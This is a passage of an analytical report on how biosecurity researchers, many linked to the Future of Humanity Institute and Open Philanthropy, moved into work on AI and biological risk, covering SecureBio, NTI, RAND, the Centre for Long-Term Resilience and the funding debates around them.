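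His research in those years was unusually broad for a biosecurity specialist. In the third quarter of 2017 he published three papers in *Health Security*. One, with Cotton-Barratt and Sebastian Farquhar, was about pricing the risks that dangerous research imposes on others. He was also setting up a bigger team for longer-term biosecurity and building a model of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations in such a large universe.

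His 2019 study of extinction with Ord and Bonsall shows how such work could lead to either biology or AI. They used humanity's survival so far to set an upper limit on the extinction risk from natural hazards. If nature had a constant yearly chance *p* of wiping humanity out, the chance of surviving *T* years would be (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of the human species, would be about two in a billion. Humans are still here, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower than 1 in 10,000 per year.

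One objection is that nobody could have observed their own species' extinction, so survival might be weaker evidence than it looks. Sandberg says the study drew on FHI's earlier work on this problem. He considers the result a strong case that human-made risks are larger than natural ones. That conclusion favours work on engineered pathogens over work on natural outbreaks, but it favours work on AI just as much. A biosecurity researcher who accepted it would have had one reason to take AI seriously long before any AI company approached them.

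Snyder-Beattie then went to Open Philanthropy to lead its programme on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. He has no confirmed work of his own on AI risk, but this means less for him than for the others, because a programme director can influence a field through other people's projects without publishing anything. His move also makes it harder to separate funded specialists from insiders, because a conventional virologist funded by his programme would have had her project approved by someone from FHI.

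His predecessor, Jaime Yassif, had a very different background. Before leading the same programme at Open Philanthropy, she was a science adviser at the US Department of Defense, where she worked on oversight of Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that secures and destroys weapons of mass destruction abroad. She also worked on global health security for the US health department. She later signed NTI's statement on AI and the life sciences. If a post at Open Philanthropy counts as longtermist, Yassif is an insider too.

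People had moved between biosecurity and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) even before the institute had a biology team. Jason Matheny, whom FHI listed among its former research associates, had worked at the Center for Biosecurity and on national security projects for the US government. At FHI he studied technology forecasting and risk assessment. He isn't among the six because FHI didn't describe his research there as biosecurity, but his career suggests that biosecurity and longtermism were connected before 2023.

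### Researchers who came from AI, or from neither

Richard Moulange moved in nearly the opposite direction. Besides his fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, he managed research on technical governance for ERA:AI, another fellowship programme. The Federation of American Scientists lists his academic interests as causal learning and "out-of-distribution robustness", which is how well a machine-learning system handles data unlike its training data. Both are ordinary subjects for an AI researcher. By the time 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he had finished his doctorate and was contributing to the International AI Safety Report's coverage of biological catastrophes that AI might enable.

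Moulange received part of his training in AI safety, so it would be wrong to count him as an outsider recruited from biosecurity. His current job at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience covers both fields, so only the order of his earlier posts shows this.

Ahuja's record is harder to put in order. Her doctoral research is on the statistics of infectious disease, but she has also worked on forecasting methods at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and on technology policy with the UN's disarmament office. At the Centre for the Governance of AI she studied how advanced AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. She also studied the difficulty of keeping AI agents under control, which need not involve biology. She is the only one of the six with confirmed work on controlling AI systems, as opposed to work on what they might help an attacker do.

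Nelly Mak looks much more like an outside newcomer. Mak wrote a doctoral thesis on the natural hosts of viruses that pass from animals to people, then did postdoctoral research on HIV. According to MATS's profile, *Nelly Mak*, Mak now works on evaluations and safeguards as a senior research scientist on SecureBio's AI team. The profile mentions no earlier post at a longtermist institution. It is too short to establish whether Mak is an outside newcomer or a funded specialist, because that depends on who paid for the earlier research.

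This specialist training is useful for testing AI. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Moulange described SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Many of its questions present a photograph or description of a failed experiment, and the test-taker has to identify what went wrong. Virologists wrote the questions, which went through several rounds of review. Human experts scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while one of OpenAI's best models in early 2025 scored around 45%. Programmers alone could have run such a test but would have struggled to write it. Mak's background therefore adds something to AI safety, and Nelson's or Sandbrink's would too, whatever institutions are on their CVs.

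### What the counts depend on

The number of the six who worked on AI is more than twice as high under a lenient definition of AI work as under a strict one.

| What counts as working on AI | Who qualifies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A post at an AI developer or a group that studies AI | Sandbrink, Ahuja | 2 of 6 |
| Such a post, or a publication on AI risk | Sandbrink, Ahuja, Nelson | 3 of 6 |
| Any of these, or a signature on the NTI statement | Sandbrink, Ahuja, Nelson, Millett | 4 of 6 |
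| Any of these, or co-writing the 2020 paper on machine learning and attribution | Sandbrink, Ahuja, Nelson, Millett, Lewis | 5 of 6 |

The second rule is the most sensible. Signing takes an afternoon at most, and the 2020 paper wasn't about dangers from AI. Requiring a post would be too strict, because it would leave out Nelson, who co-wrote one of the early reports on the subject. By the second rule, the count is three of six, and it could rise because the other three entries are blank.

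Even if these six people were a random sample of FHI's biosecurity staff, three of the six moving would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 88%. They aren't a random sample, because people with public biographies tend to be those who went on to public roles, and someone who returned quietly to a hospital would be easy to miss. That probably makes the share who moved look higher than it was.

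Everyone in the sample counts as an insider by earlier employment, because the sample was drawn from people who held a post or a doctoral place at FHI. Ahuja is a possible exception, because it is hard to establish whether the FHI place or the AI work came first. The funder test can't separate the six, since Open Philanthropy was FHI's main funder for most of the period. All six count as newcomers by discipline, since they came from medicine, biology, disease modelling or arms control, and none of them lists a degree in computer science.

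The most useful way to distinguish these researchers is by their work outside FHI. Millett, Nelson and Lewis had all worked in public health or arms control elsewhere, while Snyder-Beattie, Sandbrink and Ahuja did most of their formative work in or around Oxford. Millett's career was clearly established before he arrived at FHI. Nelson, by her own account, changed career after longtermist arguments persuaded her, and her public health training followed. A conventional post on her record may therefore be a result of those arguments rather than evidence of a separate background.

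Recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gives some evidence about shared assumptions, though only for the team as a whole. A notice for jobs that closed in October 2020 invited researchers of any background to apply, and the most junior grade required only a first degree. But applicants had to "share our interest in biological risks which credibly threaten human civilization as a whole". Most of the six had joined by then, and the faculty froze hiring at around the same time, so the notice can't show what FHI had asked of them. It does suggest that a biosecurity team could hire from many professions and still agree on what mattered most.

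A sample of FHI staff can show how many of them moved into AI work, but not what proportion of all the biosecurity specialists now working on AI came from FHI. It leaves out anyone who arrived from hospitals, government laboratories or university virology departments. Finding that proportion would require tracing the careers of everyone who works on biological risk at AI developers and testing groups. Mak's record suggests that such a search would find some outsiders.

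It would still miss the specialists who never moved into AI work, and they may disagree most with those who did and with AI safety's assumptions about biology. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that he still meets experts in biosecurity or security studies who believe the need for laboratory know-how will always protect the world from AI-assisted weapons, and that some have never heard of the Virology Capabilities Test. He isn't neutral, because he has argued publicly that this barrier is weakening, and a few conversations at conferences aren't a survey.

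## Organisations' own accounts: biosecurity groups that added AI work

Some biosecurity specialists began working on AI without changing jobs, because their employers took up the subject. Jaime Yassif already ran biology work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) when she co-wrote its 2023 report on AI, so her job history would not show the change. The organisations' own publications do show it, though organisations describe themselves favourably and rarely explain why they changed subject. Their job advertisements and first publications are more reliable, because they are dated and were written at the time for practical reasons.

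| Organisation | Original purpose | First known work on AI and biology | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Preventing engineered pandemics | A team testing AI models, by January 2024 | Contractors, then newly hired biologists and engineers |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, biosecurity unit | Advising the British government on biological threats | Report by Nelson and Rose, 2023 | Its own biosecurity staff |
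| NTI, biosecurity programme | Reducing biological threats, within a body that also works on nuclear weapons | Report, October 2023 | Its own staff and two outside specialists |
| RAND | Policy research, much of it for the US government | Senate testimony, March 2023, then a study that October | Its chief executive, then policy researchers |

All four had started by January 2024, little more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The close timing suggests a common cause. Possible causes include ChatGPT itself, Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 and the funders that some of these organisations shared.

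### SecureBio's AI team

SecureBio grew out of the work of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who invented the CRISPR gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. His plan was to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, detect new pathogens early and defend people against infection, and none of these three parts was about AI. SecureBio says the detection project began in 2021 in his MIT research group. When the organisation was new, Founders Pledge's *SecureBio* recommended it to donors as a response to threats that might endanger "the continued existence of human civilization".

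SecureBio worked closely with AI safety organisations almost from the start of its AI work. It had an AI team by January 2024, when two of its managers spoke to SoGive, which advises donors. SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio* describe how the team worked with AI companies and METR to build tests of what models could do in biology. Six months of this work cost $700,000, which paid for a team lead, a policy scientist, a research assistant and outside contractors, among others. SecureBio was also working with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, to stop models from acquiring dangerous skills in pathogen engineering. SecureBio mostly supplied the biology, while the Center led on the computing.

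Ben Mueller, one of the managers on the call, later wrote that the programme began "in response to demand from frontier AI firms". He was introducing SecureBio's new AI leadership in Donoughe's 2026 post *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a farewell post and so unlikely to be critical. The earlier notes partly support him, since AI companies were already involved. But they also show that SecureBio was paying for the work from its general funds, expected to cut back from April 2024, and thought new donations would help its AI project most. AI companies may have wanted the tests, but they apparently weren't yet paying enough to sustain the team.

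SoGive originally wrote in its notes that Esvelt, SecureBio's founder, had a doctorate in international relations and had worried about existential risk from AI before he turned to biosecurity. A reader objected that he had a biochemistry doctorate and had "always been more of a bio guy", and SoGive corrected the text.

Most of the scientists SecureBio then put in charge came from biology. Mueller met Seth Donoughe in February 2024 and soon decided he should lead the team. Donoughe was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago and spent 16 years as a research biologist studying evolution and cells. Neither he nor Mueller mentions an earlier job in biosecurity or AI. If he had none, and no longtermist funding, he is an outside newcomer, though he went from ordinary biology to AI without a biosecurity career in between.

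Jasper Götting, who took over from him in 2026, fits the usual description better. According to MATS's *Jasper Götting*, he earned a doctorate in virology and then worked on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air. He joined SecureBio in spring 2024. Another senior member of the team, Andrew Liu, had worked on tracing engineered organisms and screening DNA orders. The team also needed programmers. SecureBio's *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity*, posted on a New Zealand effective altruism job board, advertised for someone to run the tests on new models and pass odd results to specialists. SecureBio therefore added AI work largely by hiring, and it looked for at least some of its recruits within effective altruism.

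Mueller says that by 2026 the team was working with all the frontier AI labs and major government AI agencies. That is a sweeping claim from an interested party, but the contracts make it more believable. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop biological tests, after an earlier award from the US government. It won the European work in a consortium that was led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and included the Centre for the Governance of AI. SecureBio's laboratory work now also involves AI. A post on the *Opportunities Board* combines better pathogen surveillance with research on how AI affects expert biologists. SecureBio reports no active research on far-UVC or protective equipment, which had been the "defend" part of its plan, and doesn't say whether AI work displaced it.

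### What SecureBio can and cannot test

Like the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's newer tests compare AI models with expert biologists. ABC-Bench tests AI agents on technical steps towards assembling viral DNA. Mueller reports that biologists with doctorates averaged 24% and that leading models matched or beat them. In a laboratory check, a robot assembled DNA by following a protocol written by AI. On another test, World Class Biology, experts score under 15%, often because the answers depend on unpublished information.

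When Donoughe left, he explained why this method will eventually fail. Experts write the questions and check the answers, so they can't test a model that knows more than they do. SecureBio is therefore working on tasks that are too hard for people but whose answers people can still verify. For example, a model might predict the result of an experiment nobody has done, which researchers could then do to check the prediction. But that won't work for new theories or judgements about what to study, because their value may take years to become clear. Donoughe thinks the most consequential science is of this kind. He also wants more research on scientists working with AI, since tests of a model alone can mislead.

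Donoughe doubts that the need for laboratory know-how will keep protecting the world, which is the question at issue in the argument Moulange described. He writes that SecureBio's research so far suggests that scientists overestimate their own abilities and the difficulty of putting what they know into words. He gives no figures for this, and a team that tests AI's skill in biology has some interest in finding that the skill matters. But he is also a biologist arguing that his profession's expertise is easier to replace than its members think, and he writes that the prospect "does not bring me joy".

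In Donoughe's view, SecureBio lacks the institutional position and resources to coordinate the people who would have to act in a crisis, or to prepare for wide disruption to society. He moved to RAND to work on both and remained an adviser to SecureBio.

### A biosecurity unit in a think tank that already covered AI

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was working on AI well before 2023. In its 2021 job advertisement, *Head of Biosecurity Policy*, the think tank listed three subjects and planned to hire a head of policy for each. They were the safe development of AI, pandemic preparedness and the way governments manage extreme risks. The head of biosecurity would spend about 55% of their time on advocacy and 40% on developing policy. Applicants needed expertise in biosecurity policy, such as laboratory accidents or DNA screening. The duties and requirements do not mention AI.

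So only the biosecurity unit can have added AI, and the 2023 report by Nelson and Rose is its first known work on the subject. Nelson held the advertised post, so she could start working on AI without changing employer or title. But she had joined an organisation for which AI was already a main concern. In the advertisement, the organisation also required "strong alignment" with its mission and values, and promised to favour "talent, values and potential rather than experience". A unit that recruits this way can bring a doctor's knowledge to AI policy, but it is less likely to hire someone who rejects the organisation's priorities.

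The unit later hired Moulange, who had a background in machine learning and AI governance. In 2025 he, Nelson and a colleague worked with RAND on an index of AI tools for biology. The team surveyed more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, according to RAND. They rated 13 as high priorities for reducing risk and another 15 as needing case-by-case review. Many of the most dangerous were fully open source, so attackers could get them as easily as scientists could.

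The unit also kept its older subjects. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a collection of updates sent in by organisations, lists the unit's work on the costs and benefits of compulsory DNA screening in Britain and its evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on medicine supplies.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has changed its description of itself more than its structure. In 2021 it focused on "long-term challenges", and by 2024 its mission was resilience to "extreme risks". *Operations Associate*, its 2026 job advertisement, changes this to "extreme AI and biological risks". It advertised one job in the AI unit and one in the biosecurity unit, so the two subjects still have separate teams. Someone who read only the 2026 mission might wrongly think the organisation had recently moved towards AI.

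### The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its forum

NTI was founded in 2001 and was known for its arms control work long before it worked on AI. Its first known AI project in biology was a report by Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*. Three of the five authors, including Yassif, came from NTI's biosecurity programme. The others were Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Nicole Wheeler, a researcher at the University of Birmingham.

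Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 specialists in AI, biology, biosecurity and governance, who disagreed about how large the danger was and which tools accounted for most of it. Like Sandbrink, they treated chatbots and biological design tools separately, and they concluded that an attacker using either would still face large practical obstacles. Their first recommendation was an international forum, which NTI itself could run, where AI developers and biosecurity experts could agree on safeguards.

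NTI says it held a planning meeting in January 2024 with specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and security policy. In April, more than 25 people attended the forum's first full meeting online, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. Participants wanted to involve countries without advanced AI too, because for those countries, one said, "the risks will come for free". In June, participants in NTI's biosecurity initiative discussed how the forum should work, so the forum drew on a network NTI already had.

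It became the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* calls "a diverse international group". The page names 19 members who wanted to publicise their participation. At least six work at institutions in Singapore, Jordan, India, Nigeria or China, and others come from Google DeepMind, a DNA manufacturer and a fund for vaccine development. NTI's description is therefore accurate for nationality and profession. The list also includes people from the longtermist world, such as Piers Millett. Members did not have to leave their jobs to join, and a Nigerian virologist who attends a few meetings a year has a much looser connection with AI safety than someone on SecureBio's staff.

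Two of the forum's working groups brought together more than 50 experts in autumn 2024, according to Teran, writing for NTI. One studied safeguards for biological design tools, such as recording who made a design and why, and the other studied how to assess AI's risks. A participant thought the second group's strength was its expertise in fields related to AI, such as laboratory automation and DNA screening.

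In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, started another group, with technical help from SecureBio, for people who test AI models in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI (2026) distinguishes between tests of a model, tests of its safeguards and tests of what people can do with its help, and adds that "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." This qualifies Mueller's description of one SecureBio test as the "gold standard", because a model's high score in virology does not measure how much more likely an attack has become.

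### RAND's two centres

RAND, founded after the Second World War, is by far the largest of the four. By 2023 it had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. Jason Matheny became its chief executive in July 2022. In March 2023 he told a Senate committee that AI might help people design advanced biological weapons. RAND announced a preliminary study of the subject in October 2023.

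The final version was Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*. The researchers recruited 15 groups of three people and asked each to plan one of four biological attacks. Walsh (2024) reviewed the study for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and thought its limitations made it more useful as a guide to future research than as a definitive result.

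RAND used to have separate centres for biology and for technology policy. In October 2025 it merged them into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, whose name leaves out biology. But biosecurity research continued, and the newsletter announcing the merger also presented a study of respirators, air cleaning and shelters for a catastrophic pandemic.

Sella Nevo, who directs the merged centre, came from machine learning and had led a flood-forecasting team at Google. NTI's forum lists him under RAND's biology centre, so he seems to have moved from AI into biosecurity, the reverse of the move this report examines. The centre's head of biological risk, Henry Willis, is a senior policy researcher at RAND. Allison Berke, a bioengineer, works there on biosecurity and AI security and also directs a programme on biological and chemical weapons at another institute, according to the Bulletin of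 the Atomic Scientists' *Allison Berke*. A later vacancy, RAND's *Biosecurity Research Resident, AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, called for both biological and computational expertise.

Nevo told RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that the AI tests began three years earlier, when the models "couldn't really do much". The date fits the 2023 publications. RAND now runs a testing initiative with METR, and Nevo says models can work with automated laboratories to design and make potentially concerning products without human help. In August 2026 his colleague Steph Guerra proposed tiered access to biological data so that only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) noted that such restrictions might slow research.

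### How much the older institutions added

SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are young organisations that developed with longtermist support. NTI and RAND had their own histories, staff and government contacts, so they more plausibly made AI safety more institutionally diverse. But some of the people who led their work on AI and biology already had longtermist ties. Yassif had come from Open Philanthropy, and Matheny had once been a research associate at FHI.

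These connections don't prove that longtermism brought either institution to AI. Both had also worked on security for the US government, where Matheny had led White House policy on technology and national security, so either might have taken up AI anyway. They also didn't act alone, since NTI's chief executive, Ernest Moniz, and its president, Joan Rohlfing, helped shape the 2023 report's recommendations.

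The four organisations also work together a good deal. RAND produced the index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In February 2025, RAND and NTI held a workshop in Paris for about 25 experts, which Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) describe in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*. SecureBio advises NTI's group on testing. The four organisations' agreement about AI therefore should not be treated as four separate opinions.

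Still, an older institution can offer things a young one cannot. Nevo credits RAND with "credibility with the national security community", though a director can be expected to praise his own centre. Donoughe's decision is better evidence, because he gave up leading a successful team to do work at RAND that he thought SecureBio could not do alone.

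## Grants, citations and signatures: what money and names reveal

RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) are much older than SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but all four have taken money from Open Philanthropy. Some critics read grants like these as a sign that experts who look independent belong to a single network. Two investigations in 2023 tried to work out what such grants imply about the people they paid, which is harder than finding out who received them. One followed the footnotes of a policy paper, and the other looked at who was advising politicians in Washington.

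### The footnotes of one policy paper

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) examined a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI about open-source models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release this way, and gave biological weapons as one reason. 1a3orn followed all the paper's citations on biological risk to see what evidence was behind them.

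The analysis set two conditions for good evidence. A model must give people information they couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook. The lack of that information must also be a real obstacle to making a weapon. If the hard part is growing or testing a pathogen, a knowledgeable chatbot makes little difference.

By these standards, 1a3orn found the citations poor. Some gave only background on what AI could do. Others led to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's statements were the best evidence cited, but nobody outside the company could see the data behind them. Sandbrink's paper on AI and biological misuse contained no experiment, and he had called it an open question whether chatbots taught dangerous biology any better than search engines.

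The one experiment came from Kevin Esvelt, SecureBio's founder, and his co-authors. They asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and discussed ways of obtaining them. But no group tried the task with only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show what the chatbots added. Sandbrink's paper, a report from the Center for AI Safety and a statement from a meeting that Helena Biosecurity convened all cited this experiment. Readers who see the same warning in these documents might think several teams had tested it, but the documents all relied on one test.

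SecureBio published a second experiment while 1a3orn was writing. This time, people with some training in biology asked two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They found several of the necessary steps, but not all. Again, the experiment had no comparison group that used only a search engine.

1a3orn then looked up who had funded this work and found Open Philanthropy among the funders in nearly every case. It had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, which employed two of the student experiment's authors, about $0.5 million to Helena, the think tank apparently behind Helena Biosecurity, and $77,000 to Sandbrink. It had also given at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

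These sums come to about $11 million, although the post gives a total of at least "tens of millions" for the funded part of the network. About $9 million of the $11 million went to the two AI institutes, which had cited the biology, and only about $2 million went to the people who had produced it. The figures show who supported the researchers, but not whether the funder asked for the papers, because none of them connects a grant to a particular experiment.

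1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have been sincerely worried and paid for honest research that happened to lack a control group, which policy writers then overstated. Or it might have wanted, and got, science just good enough to cite in a footnote supporting a ban on open-source AI. 1a3orn allowed that the truth could lie between the two, and made the post's ending more tentative after readers objected.

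### What the grantees answered

Several people who replied under 1a3orn's post worked for organisations with the same funder. One had spent a year and a half at such an organisation and could recall only one project that began with a request from Open Philanthropy, a set of case studies on standards. The commenter also couldn't recall colleagues taking on any work because they thought the funder would like it. This is one person's experience at one organisation, and people don't always notice when they are anticipating a funder's tastes. Still, it is direct testimony about how the grants worked, and the funding figures include no comparable evidence that the funder shaped the work.

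The same commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded sceptical research too. It was the biggest donor to the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued in a paper that developing a biological weapon is far harder than learning the basic science. 1a3orn had cited the paper as good news that the community ignored, after finding no mention of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the related forum LessWrong or the institute's own website. Since the funder had supported this unwelcome argument but readers neglected it, the selection seems to have happened when people chose what to cite. The commenter similarly guessed that the pattern had more to do with which subjects excited the AI safety community than with funders.

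Other readers objected that the policy paper had never asked for a ban on existing models. It stated in a footnote that its authors did not claim existing models were already too risky. They wanted developers to assess each model and be willing to hold one back. 1a3orn accepted that the post had paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models. But the idea of a ban had some basis, since Esvelt had called for developers to withhold the weights of future models, the files needed to run them. SecureBio's second paper asked instead that developers carry insurance against catastrophes their models might cause. 1a3orn considered this effectively a ban, because hardly any open-source developer would release a model under such a rule.

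A co-author on SecureBio's second paper conceded more than the other critics had. The co-author wrote that a search-engine comparison would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the paper didn't show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The team had discussed such a comparison beforehand and decided against it. That doesn't quite fit 1a3orn's kinder explanation, an innocent oversight, but it doesn't show that a funder prompted the decision. The co-author still expected future models to be dangerous because they would work as cheap expert tutors, which a search engine can't do.

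In their 2024 RAND study, Mouton and colleagues did include teams with only the internet. They found no statistically significant difference between those teams' plans and the plans of teams that also had an AI model. RAND was also an Open Philanthropy grantee, so Open Philanthropy's funding evidently did not guarantee an alarming result.

1a3orn's evidence about citations is stronger than the evidence about money. If four documents rely on one experiment, a flaw in the experiment weakens all four, whoever paid for them. A common funder is a reason to look for that kind of dependence, but the evidence for it has to come from the footnotes.

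### Politico's reporting on Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in US congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three senior allies on AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI.

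Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest. They feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Lazzaro agreed and called the influence covert. She explained that the arrangement was legal, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover the salaries of people who work in Congress or the federal government.

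The report is weak evidence about biosecurity. Lazzaro gives the offices where the fellows worked but not their training, so we can't tell whether any were biologists. A fellow whose salary Open Philanthropy paid would count as funded by longtermists under almost any definition, but we couldn't infer from her funding what she had done before or what she thought about extinction.

A later Politico story, about RAND, is more relevant because RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had links to both biosecurity and the Future of Humanity Institute. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) repeated Politico's finding that RAND had been heavily involved in President Biden's order on AI, which made biological threats a focus of model testing. Politico connected the order's reporting requirements with effective altruism and with RAND's income from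 Open Philanthropy. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, answered that RAND's job was to research important subjects and share the results. That is an ordinary description of a think tank and doesn't settle whether the funding affected the advice.

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records $10.5 million for RAND's work on emerging technology, which came from the funder's AI programme. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND $6 million for its chief executive, Matheny, to spend as he chose, and he allocated it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. A donor who leaves that choice to a chief executive must trust his judgement, but also gives up control over the details. A biologist whom RAND hired with the money might know little about where it came from.

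The argument about government advisers continued with the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which described how Matheny, while at the White House, had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had been the centre's founding director, and Open Philanthropy had given it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding at the time. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it each month, so he is a poor example of an adviser paid by a donor.

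Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." The newspaper warned that his and Matheny's ties to the centre didn't mean that its donors dictated their opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The same caution applies to biosecurity. If Open Philanthropy picks researchers who already share its priorities, it could fund them without changing anyone's mind.

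### Who else took the money

A grant would still be useful evidence if Open Philanthropy funded only people who shared its outlook. Its records suggest otherwise.

| Recipient | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | General support and related work, 2017 | $16 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Biosecurity and global catastrophic risks, 2019 | $20.2 million |
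| NTI | Biosecurity programme | $6 million |
| NTI | Later work on biological risks, over three years | $7.8 million |
| SecureBio | General support and detection of pathogens, three grants | $8 million |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Biosecurity fellowships, policy and running costs | $6.5 million |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | General support | $5.1 million |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | General support | $4.6 million |
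| Exscientia, a drug company | Drug research on an immune protein | $2.3 million |

Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes the first of two grants to the Johns Hopkins centre. Together, the two grants were larger than the combined funding of all the recipients in 1a3orn's list, but the centre was already established before it received the money.

NTI is a similar case. Open Philanthropy made its $6 million grant partly because of NTI's record of success in nuclear security and arms control. That is a judgement about competence, and it can be explained without assuming that NTI agreed with longtermism. Open Philanthropy also thought NTI was unlikely to find much general support for its biosecurity programme elsewhere. About $2.1 million of the budget was for staff time, so the grant paid a good part of people's salaries. This fits Zabel's account of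 a field short of money.

The smaller grants are even more varied. Twenty-five consecutive entries in Open Philanthropy's database, worth about $34.4 million in total, include $427,900 for antiviral research at the University of Utah and $754,525 for a study of germ-killing ultraviolet light at the University of Pretoria. Another $43,484 went to a retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention, and $50,400 went to a publisher to make articles on laboratory safety free to read. Effective Altruism UK received only $7,500, for a networking event. Receiving a grant doesn't show that a chemist at Exscientia or a virologist in Utah has joined a movement, and the same reasoning applies to an arms-control expert at NTI.

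Some funders and recipients were connected by more than a payment. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, investigated the 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had named Jaime Yassif as the investigator of a smaller award for a biosecurity fellowship run by the same centre and the industry group SynBioBeta. When Yassif moved to NTI, it announced her arrival together with a new Open Philanthropy grant. These links are better evidence of a social connection than the dollar amounts, though they concern Snyder-Beattie and Yassif more than the scientists they funded.

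### How much a grant should change an estimate

Working for an organisation with a grant can be weak evidence that someone is an insider. Suppose that 20 of 100 biosecurity specialists are insiders, and 18 of those 20 work for an organisation with an Open Philanthropy grant. Suppose 40 of the other 80 do too, because the funder supports many conventional institutions. Then only 18 of the 58 specialists at funded organisations are insiders.

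In total, 58 people have funded employers, and 18 of them are insiders. If we know only that a specialist's employer has a grant, the chance that she is an insider is 18 in 58, or 31%, up from 20% without that information. She is still more likely than not to have come from elsewhere.

The result depends on how selective the funder is. If only 8 of the 80 others had funded employers, the chance would be 18 in 26, or 69%, and a grant would be a fairly good sign. Open Philanthropy has funded universities, drug companies and arms-control bodies, so it looks closer to the first, less selective case.

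In this example, having no grant is more informative than having one. Of the 42 specialists whose employers have no grant, only 2 (under 5%) are insiders. This would be hard to use in practice, since people change employers and other longtermist donors exist, but a critic who wants to find outsiders would do better to look for missing grants than to treat every grant as a sign that someone is an insider.

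A grant may become even weaker evidence. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. In a public call for proposals, it gave viruses engineered with AI tools as an example of a threat. A laboratory scientist who has never worked on AI might well add the subject to her application. She would then be a biosecurity specialist who took up AI with longtermist money, possibly just because the money was available.

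### NTI's grant from OpenAI

Longtermist donors are no longer alone in paying biosecurity specialists to think about AI. In 2026 OpenAI chose 14 organisations, including NTI, from more than 400 grant applicants. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reported that NTI would study how to share information about AI-related biological threats across borders and between laboratories. Hayley Severance, a deputy vice president at NTI, said that AI developers and biosecurity experts needed to know what they could legally discuss with each other.

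OpenAI committed $1 million to the grants as a whole. It hasn't said how much NTI received, but an equal division would give each organisation about $71,000, less than 1% of NTI's three-year grant from Open Philanthropy. Each recipient can also get up to $1 million in credit for OpenAI's models, which might be worth far more than the cash. Severance told Scientific American that NTI would use the credit to help tag information for its analysis.

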